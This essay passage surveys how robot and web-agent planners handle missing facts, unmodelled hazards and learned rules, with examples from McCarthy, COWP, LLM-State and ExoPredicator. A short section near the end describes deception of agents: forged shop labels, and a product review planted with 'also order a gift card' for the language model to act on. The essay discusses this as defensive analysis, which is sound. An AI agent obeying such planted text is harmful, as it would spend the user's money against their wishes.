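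Every hypothesis starts as unknown. As in Zhao and colleagues' system, the planner assumes that each check will give the result the plan needs. It also heavily penalizes handling an object while a hypothesis about it is unverified, so the checks come early in the plan. When a user asked for a zero-sugar drink, the robot guessed that there was one in the fridge, picked up a drink there and rejected it after a closer look. It then tried the kitchen island and found the right one.

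Another robot had to set a microwave to 40 seconds. HUME estimated that each press of the plus button adds 10 seconds, which would mean four presses. After the first press, the display showed that the button adds 5, and the system corrected the rule. A planner that treated the estimate as fact would have stopped at 20 seconds, even though its plan was valid under that rule. Xiao and colleagues call this a silent failure.

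HUME, which checks its hypotheses, performed better than versions that had no hypotheses or took every hypothesis as true. This held in simulation and in five tasks on a real robot, whether a classical planner or GPT-4.1 did the planning. The real-robot tests had only three trials per task, and the researchers repeated failed movements until they worked, so those results measure planning, not how well the robot grips objects.

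Under the closed-world assumption, a classical planner can prove that no plan exists. In an open world, there may always be another place to search, such as a cupboard the agent has not yet found. Xiao and colleagues note that proving a task impossible is generally intractable in this setting, and HUME stops after a fixed number of attempts.

HUME also takes its missing concepts from the instruction. It can get "hot", "veggie", "burger" and "desk" from "Serve me a hot veggie burger at a desk", but it can't learn anything about glass from "Bring me the apple".

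### The glass behind the apple

In the earlier example of the open fridge, a wine glass stands just behind the apple. The kitchen's model has no predicates for one object being behind another, for fragility or for collisions. The robot's facts are all correct: it is at the fridge, the door is open, the apple and the glass are inside, and its hand is free. So the checker approves pick(apple, fridge). As the gripper closes around the apple, its fingertips push the glass over and break it.

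Checking the result doesn't reveal that the glass broke, because the predicted state matches the real one fact for fact. The robot holds the apple, and inside(glass, fridge) is still true because the pieces are lying on the shelf.

The action model is sound in the sense used so far, because the skill changed exactly the facts that the model lists. The false assumption is that the goal and the safety rules describe what people want. The owner wants a rule against breaking things, but can't write one without a predicate for broken things. If an engineer adds broken(x) to the vocabulary, the same description of "pick" becomes unsound, although nothing about the robot has changed. A model with few predicates is easier to make sound because it describes less of what can go wrong.

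The engineer could also add fragile(x) and behind(x, y), and give pick(x, y) the extra precondition

¬∃z (behind(z, x) ∧ fragile(z)).

In a fridge with 20 items, this adds 20 possible facts about fragility and 380 about which item is behind which, and a VLM has to get the relevant ones right. The rule still doesn't cover a glass beside the apple or leaning on it.

This is the qualification problem again. No one can list every possibility that would have to be ruled out. John McCarthy illustrated the problem in *Missionaries and Cannibals*, part of a longer paper on reasoning by default. In the puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. McCarthy imagines someone who suggests walking to a bridge, because the puzzle doesn't say there isn't one. Once bridges are ruled out, the person suggests a helicopter. Shown the real solution, the same person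 objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

McCarthy's proposed remedy, *circumscription*, is a rule for conjecturing that things of a certain kind exist only if the known facts require them to. For example, suppose a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it. If the known facts don't imply an obstacle, a planner using circumscription can conclude that there is none. If someone then adds that the boat has a leak, that conclusion no longer follows. Ordinary logic can't do this, because adding a fact never removes a conclusion that followed from the old ones.

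The robot could use circumscription in the same way, replacing a long list of exceptions with the single condition that picking up an object is harmless unless something makes it harmful. But nothing in the robot's facts implies that a glass behind an apple is a problem, so the robot would conclude by circumscription that picking up the apple is harmless. McCarthy called circumscription a rule of inference in puzzles but a "rule of conjecture" in life. In a real kitchen, the robot's conclusion is therefore a conjecture, but a plan checker treats it as a valid inference.

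Probabilities don't solve this either. McCarthy argued that people settle on the normal reading of a situation before they consider sea monsters, and usually don't give sea monsters a probability. A system like RoVLaP has the same limitation. It can plan for 99% of the probability in its belief, but no state in that belief contains a broken glass.

### The frame problem and the choice of predicates

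In 1969, McCarthy and Hayes described the frame problem, the difficulty of stating in logic everything that an action leaves unchanged. The small kitchen model has four actions and six predicates, and the action can change the predicate in eight of the 24 pairs. Without STRIPS's assumption that unlisted facts stay the same, a logical description would need a separate axiom for each of the other sixteen pairs. Logicians have since worked out formal versions of that assumption, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem* describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

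Philosophers asked more broadly how a robot could ever determine that it has updated everything its action affected. When the robot carried off the bowl with the apple in it, a false fact stayed in its state, but the robot could discover this when it went back for the apple. In the glass example, every fact in the state is correct, so the robot has no false fact to discover.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a stranger example, which the encyclopedia also discusses. He defined every particle in the universe as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is on. Switching off the fridge then changes a fact about every particle in the universe. So the assumption that most things stay the same works only with sensible predicates, which the logic doesn't provide. In newer systems, they often come from a neural network.

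### Rules from a language model

*Integrating Action Knowledge and LLMs for Task Planning and Situation Handling* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes COWP, a planner that queries a language model for missing rules while the robot works. To find out what can go wrong, the researchers gave 112 people online the steps of 12 household tasks and asked for a problem that might occur. The 1,085 usable answers described 202 distinct situations, such as a broken glass, a tap without water or a locked kitchen door.

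Suppose the robot plans to fill a cup and the cup turns out to be dirty. COWP then works as follows:

1. It asks GPT-3 whether it is suitable for a robot to fill a cup with water if the cup is dirty.
2. If the answer is no, it adds "the cup is not dirty" to the preconditions of filling and plans again.
3. If there is no plan left, it asks about other available objects, such as a bowl. After a "yes", it adds the rule that a bowl can hold water too.
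4. If several objects would work, it asks which one is most suitable.

In the simulation, each action had a 10% chance of running into a problem. Six volunteers judged whether the resulting plans were acceptable. ProgPrompt and Inner Monologue are earlier systems in which the language model does the planning itself, with feedback about the situation.

| | Tasks completed | Situations handled |
|---|---|---|
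| COWP | 67.8% | 36.9% |
| ProgPrompt | 61.8% | 30.1% |
| Planner with a fixed knowledge base | 55.1% | 17.3% |
| Inner Monologue | 54.0% | 22.1% |
| Closed-world planner | 44.3% | 0% |
| Language model without feedback | 10.2% | 0% |

A plan with eight actions has a 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% chance of meeting no problem, so the closed-world planner's 44.3% is about what luck alone would give. Handling 37% of situations is also better than it sounds, because some situations, such as a power cut, are ones no household robot can fix. But COWP doesn't have to detect that the cup is dirty, because the simulator provides that as a fact. The tests therefore cover only how it responds to problems it has been given.

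Ding and colleagues write that reasoning with action knowledge "ensures the soundness" of COWP's plans. The plans are sound relative to the rules, but GPT-3 may have added some of those rules just beforehand.

How risky a new rule is depends on its type. An extra precondition can only rule plans out, because any plan that meets the longer list also meets the shorter one. A wrong precondition may still do harm, for instance by stopping the robot from switching off a stove. An extra effect, or a rule that allows a new object to be used, makes new plans valid. If the language model adds a rule that a colander can hold water, the checker will accept a plan to serve water in a colander.

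It would therefore make sense to accept proposed preconditions fairly freely and to test proposed effects before relying on them, as HUME did with the microwave button. The checker could also list the model-written rules that a plan uses, since errors add up over rules as they do over facts. COWP's results suggest that the extra coverage can be well worth the added risk of error, at least where every failure counts the same. A success rate counts a refusal and a bad plan, such as the one with the colander, as equal failures, but in a kitchen with an oven and a guest's medicine, a refusal is usually much better.

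### A vocabulary that grows during the task

*LLM-State* (Chen, Xiao and Hsu, 2023) drops the fixed vocabulary altogether. GPT-4 keeps a list of relevant objects with whatever attributes seem useful, such as "food: in microwave, warm". It also writes a summary of what the robot has done and why recent actions may have failed. In one example, the robot can't put a second slice of bread in the toaster. The summary includes the possible explanation that the toaster holds only one slice at a time, although nobody had written a rule about its capacity.

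On seven long tasks in VirtualHome, the system succeeded in 27 of 35 attempts, five per task. The same model without the record succeeded in three. The written summary seems to have mattered most. Success fell to 14% without it, but only to 65% without the structured list of objects, the part that looks most like a symbolic state.

GPT-4 also infers attributes that a camera can't show. If the robot has put milk in the microwave and switched it on, GPT-4 labels the milk "hot". This is a reasonable assumption, but it is wrong if the microwave is broken. The tests excluded most such errors because the system was given perfect object detection and a signal showing whether each action had succeeded. To allow an open vocabulary, Chen and colleagues let GPT-4 choose actions without written preconditions and effects, so a validator has nothing to check the plan against.

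### Processes that run on their own

The five-step apple plan leaves the fridge open, so the milk may be sour by morning, although no action in the model sours milk. In classical PDDL, only the agent's actions change the state of the world. The extension PDDL+ can describe other processes, but a person has to write them.

*ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) learns such processes. Each one has conditions that start it, conditions that must hold throughout, an effect, and a probability distribution for the delay between start and effect. For example, a jug starts to fill when it is under a running tap and is full after, say, ten time steps. If the robot removes the jug after six, it never becomes full. Otherwise it is full at step ten, whatever the robot is doing. The robot also has a "wait" action that lasts until some fact changes, and the planner jumps from one change to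 the next instead of simulating every moment.

In this system the rule that facts stay the same is a matter of degree. If a process with strength W is due to make a false fact true, and the learned weight for staying the same is F, the fact becomes true with probability

e^W / (e^W + e^F).

With W = 8 and F = 5, this is about 0.95. With no process due, the fact changes anyway with probability 1 / (1 + e⁵), or about 0.007.

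The system starts with one or two demonstrations and then practises. It splits its recordings into segments wherever the facts change, discards the segments whose changes its own actions explain, and groups the rest by what changed. As in pix2pred, the facts that held at the start of every segment in a group are the possible conditions. These can form up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, so a language model proposes a few plausible ones, and the system uses a statistical score to pick the one that best explains the data without being too complicated.

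Liang and colleagues tested the system in five simulated table-top worlds, with 50 new tasks in each and five runs. It solved nearly all tasks in the worlds with a coffee machine, with toppling dominoes, and with a ball that fans blow through a maze. It solved more than 80% in the two that involved watering plants and boiling water. It needed at most three rounds of practice. Giving processes different delays was essential, since a version with hand-written processes that all had the same delay solved almost no tasks.

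The failures in the boiling tasks point to a missing rule. Water spills if the tap runs with no jug under it or with a full one, but the system learned only the first rule, so a plan that left a full jug under a running tap could still count as safe. One reason may be that the method allows only one process for each effect. Liang and colleagues argue that a subtler predicate can make up for this, and their hand-written model has one that means "no jug at the tap, or a full one". But the language model is prompted not to combine conditions with "or" when it invents predicates.

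The experiments also simplify perception. As in VisualPredicator, the predicates are programs that can query a VLM, but in the tests they read the objects' features directly from the simulator, so the robot knows for certain how full the jug is. The experiments show that a robot can learn delayed processes from very little experience when its information is correct, but they don't test how it would cope with a VLM that can't see the water level.

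### Checks for web agents

A web agent faces both hidden facts and outside events, since it sees one page at a time while prices and stock change elsewhere. *NesyProAct* (2026) describes the typical result as coherent reasoning based on "silently invalidated premises". For instance, an agent may correctly work out the delivery date and discount for shoes that were never added to the basket.

The system gives the language model typed definitions of states, actions, transitions and subgoals. During the task, the model uses these definitions to write small test programs that check whether a step can run and whether it made progress. After "add to basket", a test might compare the number of items in the basket with the number before. If a test fails, the agent goes back to the page to correct its state before planning further.

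On the simulated websites of WebArena, NesyProAct improved on ASI's scripts by 17.8%. Starting from ASI's published success rate of 40.4%, that would be about 48% if the gain is relative, or 58% if it is in percentage points. Even with the small model GPT-4o-mini, NesyProAct did 5.1% better than ASI with Claude 3.5. But the system writes its tests from its own expectations, so they can miss errors. For example, a test that counts the items in the basket passes even if the shoes are the wrong size.

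Michelson, Bibal and Minton (2026), in *Agents on a LEASH*, split the work into very small tasks, each with an observation before and after the action. In a single, narrow case, their agent accurately screened articles submitted to a journal and did no harm, while a commercial agent sometimes did well and sometimes behaved in a "grossly uncontrolled" way.

Websites could also supply the missing action model. *Position: Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (2026) proposes that each site offer documented functions with preconditions and postconditions, so that agents don't have to guess what a button does. This would prevent many misunderstandings on honest sites, but a dishonest shop could publish a false postcondition as easily as a misleading button.

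### Observations that someone has arranged

Deception differs from ordinary error because the deceiver picks which fact to falsify. A VLM that misreads one page in a thousand is excellent for normal browsing, but an attacker who finds such a page can show it to every visitor. Conformal prediction doesn't protect against this, because the attacker looks for cases unlike the labelled ones.

Looking again at a forged label can make an agent more confident in it if the system, like RoVLaP, counts every look as new evidence. The agent needs evidence that whoever forged the label doesn't control. For example, a shop writes both its order button and its confirmation page, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is true, but the customer's bank keeps a separate record of what the shop charged.

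A fixed symbolic interface limits the damage from text that someone plants for the language model to read, such as a product review that says "also order a gift card". If the model may only fill in listed facts, the review can cause the model to fill one in wrongly, but it can't add a goal or an action. This protection weakens as the model gets more freedom. If the model may also propose rules, as in COWP, a planted sentence could become a rule that the checker uses.

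### What the agent can notice

An agent can detect a failure at run time only if something it measures differs from what it would measure in a successful run. If the door swings shut or someone takes the apple, a predicted fact becomes false and ordinary monitoring detects it. The agent also detects the higher air fare, provided it rereads the price before paying. The robot doesn't detect the chopping board until it opens the oven.

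Once the robot has mistaken the insulin pen for a marker, none of its later checks reveal the error. When it checks whether the marker is on the desk, the check passes because the pen is there. The robot would discover the mistake only if it had a category for objects it doesn't recognise and asked its owner before moving them.

Systems that invent predicates from contradictions also miss the broken glass. SkillWrapper requests a new predicate when its model can't distinguish a success from a failure, but here the pick succeeded. ExoPredicator's robot could learn about spilled water because a spill counted as a task failure. A robot can learn about broken glass only if someone marks the outcome as bad or a sensor registers something unexpected.

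*SCOPE* (2026) has an agent explore and handle objects to try to complete its symbolic description before it plans. The agent can add what it encounters, such as an object it hasn't listed or a property it discovers by handling something. But it has no test for whether the description is complete, because that would need a list of everything that matters.

A motion planner can protect some objects without identifying them. If it keeps the arm away from every shape except the apple, it would avoid the glass, as long as the camera detects that something is there. Glass is hard for depth cameras to detect, so the arm should also stop when it detects unexpected contact. Neither measure would help with the insulin pen, because the robot can pick it up and carry it without difficulty.
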